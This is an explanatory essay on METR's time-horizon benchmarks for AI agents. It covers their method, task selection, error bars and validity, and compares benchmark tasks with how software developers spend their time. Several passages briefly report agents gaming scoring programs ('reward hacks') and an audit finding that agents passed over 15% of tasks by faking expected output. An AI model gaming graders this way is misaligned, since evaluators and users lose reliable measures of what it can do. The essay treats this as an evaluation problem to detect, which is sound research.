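# How well task-length benchmarks represent real long-horizon software work

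## What task-length benchmarks measure

Task-length benchmarks test AI agents on tasks rated by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so it can carry out a task in many steps. The best-known result from such a benchmark is the "time horizon" published by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

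Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated that OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The chart of that trend soon became well known outside the research field. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who took it as proof that machines will soon do most of what a skilled person can, worriers who took it as a warning of catastrophe, and chief executives who changed their companies' strategy. The chart is based only on tasks from programming and AI research.

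Measuring tasks by how long they take people helps researchers compare AI systems built years apart. An ordinary benchmark gives the share of tasks a model solves, so it stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that comparing a 2017 system with a 2025 one used to mean comparing different benchmarks by impression. A scale in minutes can cover both a three-second question and a day-long project. Rein also wanted to measure something other than expertise, because models could already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can, yet they struggled with errands. He thinks a task's length may track the number of steps it needs better than how clever one has to be.

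### From attempts to a horizon

The evaluator starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks on which every agent gets a score. A task in METR's suite consists of written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result automatically.

People attempt the tasks first, and each timed attempt is called a baseline. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and has them work in the same computing environment as the agents. It records their screens to catch cheating and pays bonuses for success and for speed. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

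This calculation excludes failed attempts. Of the 558 baselines that Kwa and colleagues used for tasks longer than about a minute, 286 succeeded. They ignored the rest because people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it sensible to give up early and move on. Hard tasks therefore look shorter than they are, because the times come only from people who succeeded. Where nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimated the time.

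So human times are only approximate. In a modelling note, METR (2026) puts 80% of single baselines within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. This noise tends to inflate the longest ratings and therefore the horizons of the strongest agents. One attempt to correct for it lowered those horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that adding the failed attempts back in raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis, which is a good reason to trust the trend more than any single agent's figure.

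The agent then gets the same instructions and tools as the people did. The model proposes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. METR runs the agent six to eight times on each task and counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent games the scoring program without doing the task.

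The last step relates the two sets of results. Agents succeed less often as human time grows, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in this form:

logit p = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The logit of p is the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. The number a is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR uses logistic regression to fit a and b to the agent's actual successes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that several crossword puzzles of different sizes do not count as wholly separate evidence.

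The horizon for any chosen success level is the t at which the curve reaches that level:

t = 2^((a − logit p) / b)

For an invented agent with a = 4.8 and b = 0.6, the logit is zero at the 50% horizon, so t = 2^(4.8/0.6) = 2^8 = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At the 80% horizon, the logit is ln 4, or about 1.386, so t = 2^((4.8 − 1.386)/0.6) ≈ 2^5.69, or about 52 minutes. On the same curve, the agent has a 78% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 24% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

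Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons if their slopes differ. A second invented agent with a = 9.6 and b = 1.2 also has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes, but its 80% horizon is about 115 minutes, more than double the first agent's. The first agent is more typical of the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

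METR calculates error bars by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve thousands of times. The error bars are wide, as lead author Thomas Kwa showed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a post for METR on the measure's limits (2026). The model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all their horizons in the same direction.

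### The tasks in METR's suite

METR assembled its suite from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the tasks and covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) is a small set of open-ended machine-learning projects. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps that take seconds, which METR wrote so that early models such as GPT-2 could pass some of the tasks.

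| Source | Human time per task, 2025 suite | Tasks, March 2025 | Tasks, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

In one short SWAA task, the agent sees four file names and has to pick the file most likely to contain a password, which is "credentials.txt". In a mid-length task, which takes a person 56 minutes, the agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In one long task, from RE-Bench, the agent gets a language model whose embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers) are in scrambled order, and has to restore as much of the model's original performance as possible. People had a fixed eight hours for each RE-Bench task, so METR rates each of these tasks at eight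 hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

All of this is technical work on a computer, and Rein gave three reasons for the choice. METR worries most about risks that depend on skill in software, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers concentrate on the same fields. Code is also far easier to check with a program than a short story is. Rein acknowledged that a benchmark in the fields developers concentrate on will overstate what their models can do elsewhere.

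METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the larger suite in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors, or agents could too easily game the task. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars at the upper end of the range. Only five of those 31 tasks have a measured human time, however. Across all lengths, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 of 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with lengths from human baselines. Estimated lengths are therefore most common among the long tasks, where the strongest agents now score, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

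*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update from November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Common misreadings

In the phrase "a time horizon of four hours", the four hours are how long the task would take a person, used as a measure of difficulty, not how long the agent works by itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The amount of work alone does not make a task long either. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up.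 A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Handing an agent all work shorter than its horizon is a more serious mistake, because the agent fails half the time on tasks at the horizon. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who does not know in advance which third a job belongs to still has to check everything. Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are expensive or hard to spot. No one can read the horizon for such a rate off the present curve, and he estimates that measuring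 a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

Doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Even if the agent needs help half as often, Kwa expects each remaining failure to be more complicated and require more human labour.

### Context and validity

METR's tasks are low-context, meaning that a person can do them without prior knowledge of the project, its code or its people. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, the maintainer of a software package remembers past bugs, can guess where a new one lies, and knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch today or a thorough repair next month.

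A task's measured length depends heavily on how well the person doing it knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. In one case, a program crashed because a folder did not exist; a maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. METR's ratings come from people in the contractors' position, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project would probably need less time.

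We need a few terms from measurement theory to discuss how well a score on such tasks generalizes to other work. Suppose a company that sells invoicing software wants to know whether an agent could take over maintaining it. The company picks 40 old bug reports, writes an automatic test for each, and finds that the agent passes 70% of the tests.

The target population is all the real work the company wants to learn about. Here, that is everything its developers do on the invoicing software in a year. It includes fixing bugs, but also talking to accountants on the phone about how to round tax, deciding whether to replace an ageing database, and repairing shortcuts somebody took three years ago.

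External validity is how well the result on the 40 bugs holds for that target population. If the 40 reports were all small and clearly written, the agent might do much worse on the year's work, and the 70% result would have low external validity even though nothing was wrong with the tests.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the ability it is named after. The company calls its score "bug-fixing ability". If each test checks only the invoice the customer complained about, an agent can pass by treating that invoice as a special case and leaving the fault in place for all the others. The score would then measure skill at passing tests rather than fixing bugs. Testing agents on more bugs, or more varied ones, would not solve this problem.

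The two ideas overlap in practice. Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for the construct validity of time horizons, and its first question is whether the tasks represent real ones. Other questions are whether human completion times mean the same thing across tasks, whether they predict which tasks are hard for an agent, and whether equal jumps in horizon represent equal gains. On METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative, so their fairly reassuring results don't help answer that question.

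In the formula, p is the agent's average success rate on tasks of length t *from a particular distribution of tasks*, so the same agent can have a different horizon on another distribution. When METR enlarged its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because of the changed tasks and random variation between runs. METR acknowledged that it had updated its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria, and that doing so had shown how important it is to define the distribution it wants to measure. The company in the example can compare the 40 bugs with a list of its own work over a year, but METR has no such list for software work in general. Anyone applying a four-hour horizon to real projects therefore first needs to know which real work the score represents.

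## How tasks are chosen for a suite and what the choice leaves out

METR published its rules for accepting tasks because it once bought tasks from outside developers. It paid $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, and stopped accepting new submissions in November 2024. METR wanted to measure potentially dangerous capabilities, so it preferred tasks where an agent's success would be alarming or its failure reassuring. The tasks were not a random sample of software developers' work.

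The rules appear in METR's *Desiderata*, and some of them favour realism. METR would rather have a stubborn bug from somebody's own project than an olympiad problem, and it wants much of the difficulty to come from mundane trouble such as messy data or a broken Python setup. But a benchmark also has to run many times and give comparable results, so METR avoids tasks that make this hard. It gives examples of unsuitable tasks and suggests replacements:

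| Unsuitable task | METR's objection | Replacement | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a video game that people can play | A person has to score it | Make a payment system that passes automated tests | Whether people like using the result |
| Watch a large company's network for an attack | Needs many virtual machines | Find the attack in the network's logs | Reacting while the attack is under way |
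| Talk someone playing a crime victim into sending Bitcoin | Needs a person in every run | Build a phishing site that looks like a real exchange | The conversation |
| Write an interpreter for Python | Models have probably seen Python's own code in training | Write an interpreter for a new, obscure language | Work that resembles public code |

For the game, network and scam tasks, METR keeps the technical part of the job and drops the part that involves people or a live system. The interpreter task instead reflects a preference for novel tasks. That preference may make the suite harder than ordinary work, because much paid programming resembles public code and agents are probably good at it for that reason.

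### What the rules keep out

A task has to be self-contained, and the agent ideally works in an isolated environment on one virtual machine. This excludes work in a familiar codebase, which is what a company's own developers do all day. The agent also never returns to its earlier decisions. An agent building invoicing software might choose a database design that makes next year's tax change hard to implement, but the task ends before then. Both omissions probably make scores overstate how well agents would do real work. METR bases task lengths on how long people new to the code take, so a "four-hour" task may take someone who knows the code less than an hour, and the agent loses no points for a design that causes trouble later.

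METR also wants each task to have at most one large hard step, and suggests splitting a long task that falls into two clear parts. This is sound, because an agent that can do 95 of 100 parts but gets stuck on an early one would fail the whole task, and its score wouldn't show that it could do the rest. But real projects often have several hard steps in a row. An agent that completes each of five independent steps 80% of the time completes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The fitted curve can reflect this drop only if the suite contains tasks with several hard steps.

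Tasks also need clear instructions. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience as a reviewer for Terminal Bench, a benchmark for agents that use a command line. A good task has an unambiguous goal, ideally described in two paragraphs, and an agent that follows the instructions will pass the tests. At the invoicing company, a developer first has to work out what the goal is. Two accountants may want different rounding rules, and the developer has to discover this, explain what each rule would cost and get them to agree. A suite of clear tasks gives the agent the result of those negotiations, which raises its score. Faulty instructions lower it. Bercovich warns of task writers who build an answer they know into the reference solution without giving the agent any way to discover it. A capable agent then fails a task it could have completed after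 asking one question.

Agents on METR's suite have no one to ask, because METR prefers tasks that run without human involvement. One evaluation takes about a thousand runs, and METR would have to find a customer or colleague for each. The suite therefore leaves out talking with stakeholders and handing work over to a colleague. It is hard to tell whether this makes agents look better or worse than they would in real work. They may be poor at such exchanges, but during tests they also lack colleagues who could answer questions and catch mistakes. In his January 2026 note on limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that an AI with a three-year horizon might replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction.

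METR also looks for tasks that suit agents' strengths, meaning work in code, on the command line or in other text. This excludes jobs such as clicking through a graphical program to see why a customer's screen looks wrong, and it probably raises scores.

Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Terminal Bench similarly rejects tasks that an average undergraduate could solve in less than a few days. Choosing tasks this way excludes routine work that models already do well, which at first makes scores lower than they would be on a fair mixture. It also excludes work far beyond current models, so as models improve, they may quickly pass most of the suite while still being unable to do that harder work. Kwa acknowledges that this selection method could cause bias, even though METR tries to make its tasks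 equally fair to people and models.

Most of these effects make the score too high for ordinary software work, but no one can calculate their combined size from the rules alone. One METR researcher described the suite as fairly representative of well-defined, low-context, measurable software tasks that need no graphical interface. The researcher guessed, more speculatively, that horizons on most other software tasks are within a factor of about ten of the suite's. For a four-hour horizon, that would mean 24 minutes to 40 hours. If the horizon on other work were always ten times shorter, agents would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later (log₂ 10), or almost two years at one doubling every seven months. The gap may be larger for some work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success at 33 and 41 times those that OpenAI and Google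 found internally.

### Training on tasks that a program can grade

METR wants a program to grade each task and advises against using a language model as the judge. Terminal Bench allows a language model judge only in rare cases, and only if it practically never makes a mistake. These rules exclude whatever a program can't check, such as whether the next developer will be able to follow the code. METR has begun to loosen its rule. In its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them.

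Automatic grading also raises scores through training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method AI companies use, a model tries a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful ones. Every automatically graded benchmark task comes with the scoring program this method needs, so companies can train on very similar tasks. They can't as easily train a model to get two accountants to agree, because success there is hard to define and may take months to show. A model can therefore improve faster on benchmark-like tasks than on other work, even if nobody has copied any benchmark tasks. In his note for METR, Kwa argues that to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which is hard.

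The tasks' subjects overlap with AI companies' priorities. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, notes that most HCAST tasks of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI had openly targeted these skills. A company that trained on many such problems could raise its model's time horizon, deliberately or not.

There is little sign that models have memorized METR's tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates horizons without those tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5–10%. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the drop almost entirely to the RE-Bench tasks, of which there are only five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained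 on any of the public tasks. METR observes that the model is particularly good at optimization problems in general, and this strength apparently added almost five hours to its horizon.

Badly written grading programs can inflate scores further. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents. It found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by cheating, for example by faking the expected output.

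### The shortage of long tasks

METR has the fewest tasks at the lengths where it most needs them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite are rated at eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. Nearly all of those 31 ratings are estimates. The original suite had a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in it between one and four hours, although the leading models moved through that range in 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents solved most of it.

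METR's rules contributed to the shortage of long tasks. In *Bounty*, an early call for tasks, METR asked for some that would take a person more than 20 hours. It later set six to eight hours as the ideal length and discouraged tasks longer than about ten hours.

Long tasks are also expensive. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which would bring the cost to $32,000. About half of the attempts in the original suite failed. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

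Machine time also limits which tasks a suite can include. Bercovich wrote a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP on a virtual machine. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and the task was left out of the official Terminal Bench dataset because it took too long to run. Work that involves waiting for a gradual release or a month of customer data is even less likely to be included.

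Because there are so few long tasks, each one strongly affects a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was about 14.5 hours, but METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less might have changed it to eight or 20 hours.

Filling the gap is difficult because most work that takes a person more than two days isn't self-contained, and task writers have to cut more away to make it so. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a set of long tasks called MirrorCode. In one of them, an agent recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics program. The original program provides an exact specification and a way to check the copy, which few projects of several weeks have. MirrorCode resembled METR's existing tasks less than METR had hoped, and models could solve part of it before it was finished. Nguyen and Fithian add that success may not keep falling at the same rate beyond 30 hours,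 so even a good set of longer tasks might not extend the present scale in a simple way.

### Sampling error and coverage error

Adding tasks narrows METR's error bars, but it doesn't necessarily make the suite more representative. The error bars reflect sampling error, which arises because METR could have chosen other, similar tasks. They leave out coverage error, which comes from kinds of work missing from the suite.

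The error bars don't account for kinds of work missing from the suite, because they come from resampling the suite itself, a method called the bootstrap. The method draws thousands of new samples from the suite's 80 or so task families, with some families appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all. The error bar covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. If no family in the suite includes a customer who changes her mind, none of the samples will include one.

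The invoicing company's agent fixed 70% of 40 bugs, with a 95% error bar from about 56% to 84%. If bugs make up 30% of the year's work and the agent manages only 20% of the rest, it succeeds on 35% of all the work (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20%), far below the bottom of the error bar. Testing it on 4,000 bugs would shrink the error bar to 69–71% and make the company more confident in a figure that is still twice the true one.

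METR's suite changed in a similar way in January 2026, when it gained new tasks but no new source of work, since they all came from HCAST, already its largest source. The upper end of the error bar for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If adding more HCAST tasks can shift the estimate this much, adding entirely different work could plausibly shift it more. The METR researcher who guessed at a factor of ten was also more worried about how relevant HCAST-like tasks are to real life than about how well HCAST represents such tasks.

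Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 tasks at each length. This fits a statistical rule of thumb that if an agent passes 300 independent tasks without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time (3/300) on tasks of that kind. Kwa also wants the 300 tasks to be highly diverse and realistic, because a narrower set could miss the type of task that the agent fails in real use. METR's whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. Even a few faulty tasks would spoil the measurement. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

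## What software developers do, compared with what benchmarks contain

Without a full list of real software work, the best substitute is research on how developers spend their time. In the main studies, they spend roughly a tenth to a fifth of it writing code.

### How developers spend their time

Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, analysed 5,971 responses from professional developers at Microsoft. According to a newsletter from DX, the researchers collected the responses over four months and asked developers about their previous workday. On a typical day, the developers spent 17% of their time coding, 15% in meetings, 14% fixing bugs and 10% on email. Testing took 8%, code review 5%, specifications 3% and documentation 1%.

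Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reprint these shares and compare them with their own survey of 192 engineers, who worked from home for many different employers in April 2020. Those engineers reported 18% for coding, 11% for testing, 10% for bug fixing and 8% for meetings. Across all 15 activities, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.84, which is high for such different groups. (The coding share at Microsoft also circulates as 15%, for example in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025). Russo and colleagues use both numbers.)

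Developers vary widely around these averages. In the 2020 survey, the standard deviation of the coding share was 17 percentage points, almost as large as the average. The Microsoft researchers also found that workdays fell into six types, including coding days, bug-fixing days and meeting days. A benchmark suite that matched the average day would therefore still represent many actual workdays poorly.

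People also misremember how they spent their time. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues therefore installed a monitoring program on the computers of 20 developers at four companies, for an average of 11 workdays. Every ten seconds it recorded which program and window were in use, and the researchers sorted these records by activity. Coding took up 21% of the time, email 14.5%, work-related web browsing 11.4%, and planned and informal meetings together about 10%. When a computer was idle, the researchers could tell whether its owner was at lunch or in a meeting only if the developer reported it. They also couldn't classify the 12% of the time spent in remote-desktop windows. The true shares of both coding and meetings may well be higher.

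In the logs, developers used a debugger 0.4% of the time, while developers at Microsoft reported spending 14% of their time fixing bugs. These numbers don't conflict, because someone fixing a bug mostly reads and edits code, which the logs count as coding. Definitions matter even more in two studies that *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites. One observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. The other, a JetBrains survey, found that coding takes more than 60% of working time if it includes debugging and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). So the claim that developers spend only 15% of their time coding holds only if coding is defined narrowly, and benchmark tasks include a good deal of the reading and debugging that this definition leaves out.

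*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent figures from a survey of 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States, conducted in June and July 2024. The developers reported how many hours they had spent on 16 activities in the past five workdays. Communication and meetings took about 12%, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. These figures seem to be medians, which would explain why all the shares look low. Only 8% of the 6,000 developers invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security campaign that may have made the week atypical. In the developers' ideal week, coding would take 20% and design 15%.

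### What coding agents have changed

All of these figures predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. Newer research suggests that developers now spend less time writing code and more time directing agents and checking their work, but it doesn't provide a new breakdown of the whole week.

The most direct evidence comes from screen recordings in a METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Researchers labelled what developers were doing as they worked on 74 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) in open-source projects. When the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead wrote prompts, waited for AI output and reviewed it. They were also idle somewhat more often. The recordings cover only work on the issues, so they can't show whether meetings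 became longer or shorter.

Surveys from 2026 also suggest a shift from writing code to reviewing it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second survey 82% thought they were spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six development tasks for which respondents did not, on average, report saving time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. It found that 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, though most respondents said that agents reduced their workload. The size of the shift is unknown because these surveys measure perceptions and METR's recordings are too old to represent current agents.

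Design may be changing too. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that developers hand design decisions over to AI, but no detectable difference for writing algorithms. Agents also change which tasks people attempt. Of the 74 substantive answers about an agent's main value in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31% were about speed on usual tasks and 30% were about work in unfamiliar code, fields or technologies. Some of that work would never have happened without an agent, so no earlier time-use study could have counted it. The work that a benchmark should represent is therefore changing while people try to measure it.

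### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

Researchers can also start from the benchmarks and match each task to a category of human work. They usually take the categories from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes more than 900 occupations and nearly 19,000 tasks. It also lists 41 general work activities common to many occupations, such as "getting information".

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did this for 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They built two trees of categories from O\*NET. One runs from job family to occupation to task, for example from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. The other runs from four broad groups, such as "interacting with others", down to the 41 activities. They then gave GPT-5 a benchmark task's instructions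 and the list of categories, and asked it to pick every category that applied. To save money, they labelled a sample of about 10,000 tasks and stopped sampling a benchmark when new tasks added hardly any new categories.

Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in the computer and mathematical job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers class 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. These figures are more relevant to the whole economy than to software, because a benchmark could consist entirely of software development tasks and still leave out most of a developer's day.

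The results by activity are more useful here. The benchmarks concentrate on "getting information" and "working with computers", and contain very little from the group "interacting with others". Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues stress that the two favoured activities represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, but these shares are ordinary, because the average is 2.4% if employment is divided among 41 activities. The imbalance comes from how many benchmark tasks cover these two activities.

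To get those percentages, the researchers multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by O\*NET's rating of how important an activity is to the job, so the percentages aren't shares of working hours either. An importance rating is an average of survey answers (on a five-point scale for O\*NET's task ratings), and an activity can be essential while taking only ten minutes a week.

Coverage is the percentage of categories that include at least one of a benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported bugs in public Python projects, covers 7 of the 41 activities. Terminal Bench covers 12, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, covers 23. All 43 benchmarks together cover 35. One task is enough for a category to count as covered, so the total can be high even if the benchmarks barely test how agents deal with people. METR's HCAST and RE-Bench are not among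 the 43. Terminal Bench is probably the most similar to them, because its agents also work on the command line.

A correctly labeled task can still be unrealistic. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that 27% of tasks involve only one activity, while about a third involve four or more. They also divided agents' work into steps that each had a recognizable goal, such as adjusting the fonts of a title. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six or fewer of these steps.

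### How far to trust the labels

People agreed with the language model's labels about 90% of the time, but the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of this check. In the main text, two annotators checked a random sample of 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for job categories and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. According to the appendix, the students saw the model's label and judged whether it fitted. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so agreement might have been lower if the students had chosen labels from the full list themselves.

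If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 1,900 of the 19,179 examples are mislabeled. That many errors could not produce the concentration on programming, but they could greatly change the shares of small categories. Legal work has only about 58 examples, so its share could halve or double if a few dozen examples were wrongly added to or left out of that category.

Another mapping shows that a benchmark can be matched to an activity without requiring a model to do it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 benchmark identifiers to the same 41 activities and found at least one for 24 of them. The other 17 were physical and managerial. "Assisting and caring for others" has 21 benchmarks, but these include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. "Developing objectives and strategies" has only two, one of which is the bar exam for lawyers.

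O\*NET's wording can also mislead. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) warns that a task may sound suitable for AI but depend on physical access or real-time interaction. For example, "getting information" for an agent on a benchmark usually means reading files, but for the developer at the invoicing company it may mean phoning an accountant.

A benchmark that starts from occupations can still fail to represent their work fully. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) first identified the main skills in computer-based occupations and then created tasks for each skill, including writing and design. But it kept TheAgentCompany's format, including the limits of automatic grading.

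The most useful mapping for software is by project phase rather than occupation. In *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned 178 coding benchmarks to the phase each mainly tests. About 61% test implementation, 5% requirements and 3% design. The survey counts each benchmark once, whatever its size, and includes many that involve no agent, so these percentages don't show how tasks are divided among phases in suites like METR's.

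The few benchmarks for requirements and design also cover only a narrow part of that work. Most of the nine requirements benchmarks use tasks with a fixed text and a single accepted answer, such as sorting written requirements into classes. The researchers found none for requirements management, which includes handling changed and conflicting requests. Benchmarks for user interface design mostly ask a model to find or describe existing screens rather than design new ones.

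### The two side by side

The table combines the time-use studies with information about METR's suite from its rules and task descriptions. The ranges come from the two Microsoft surveys, the 2020 survey and the logs, where their categories are close enough to compare.

| Activity | Share of working time | Presence in task-length suites |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 11–21% | Central |
| Debugging and fixing bugs | 9–14% | Common, mostly in unfamiliar code |
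| Testing | 8–11% | Agents can run tests, but the evaluator's tests decide the score |
| Code review | 1–5% | No colleague to discuss a change with |
| Meetings, email and informal talk | 12–25% | Absent |
| Requirements and specifications | 3–6% | Mostly settled in the instructions |
| Architecture and system design | 6% (one survey) | Some, but the task ends before the design causes trouble |
| Documentation | 1–5% | Little, because a program can't judge how clear it is |
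| Operations, such as monitoring and customer support | No comparable figure | Logs and isolated machines instead of live systems |

Other coding benchmarks have similar gaps. *RigorBench* (2026) examined nine major ones and found that none measured how well an agent plans or whether it keeps the codebase in good condition.

In the larger Microsoft survey, the first four rows add up to 44% of a typical day, but this doesn't show how much of a developer's job task-length suites represent, because hours are a poor guide to how much an activity matters. At the invoicing company, a ten-minute phone call about how to round tax can determine whether three weeks of programming are of any use. Specifications take only 3% of the typical day, yet a mistake in them can spoil much of the other work. Meyer, Barr and colleagues found that developers considered meetings unproductive only during development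 phases. During planning, specification and release, meetings were common and constructive.

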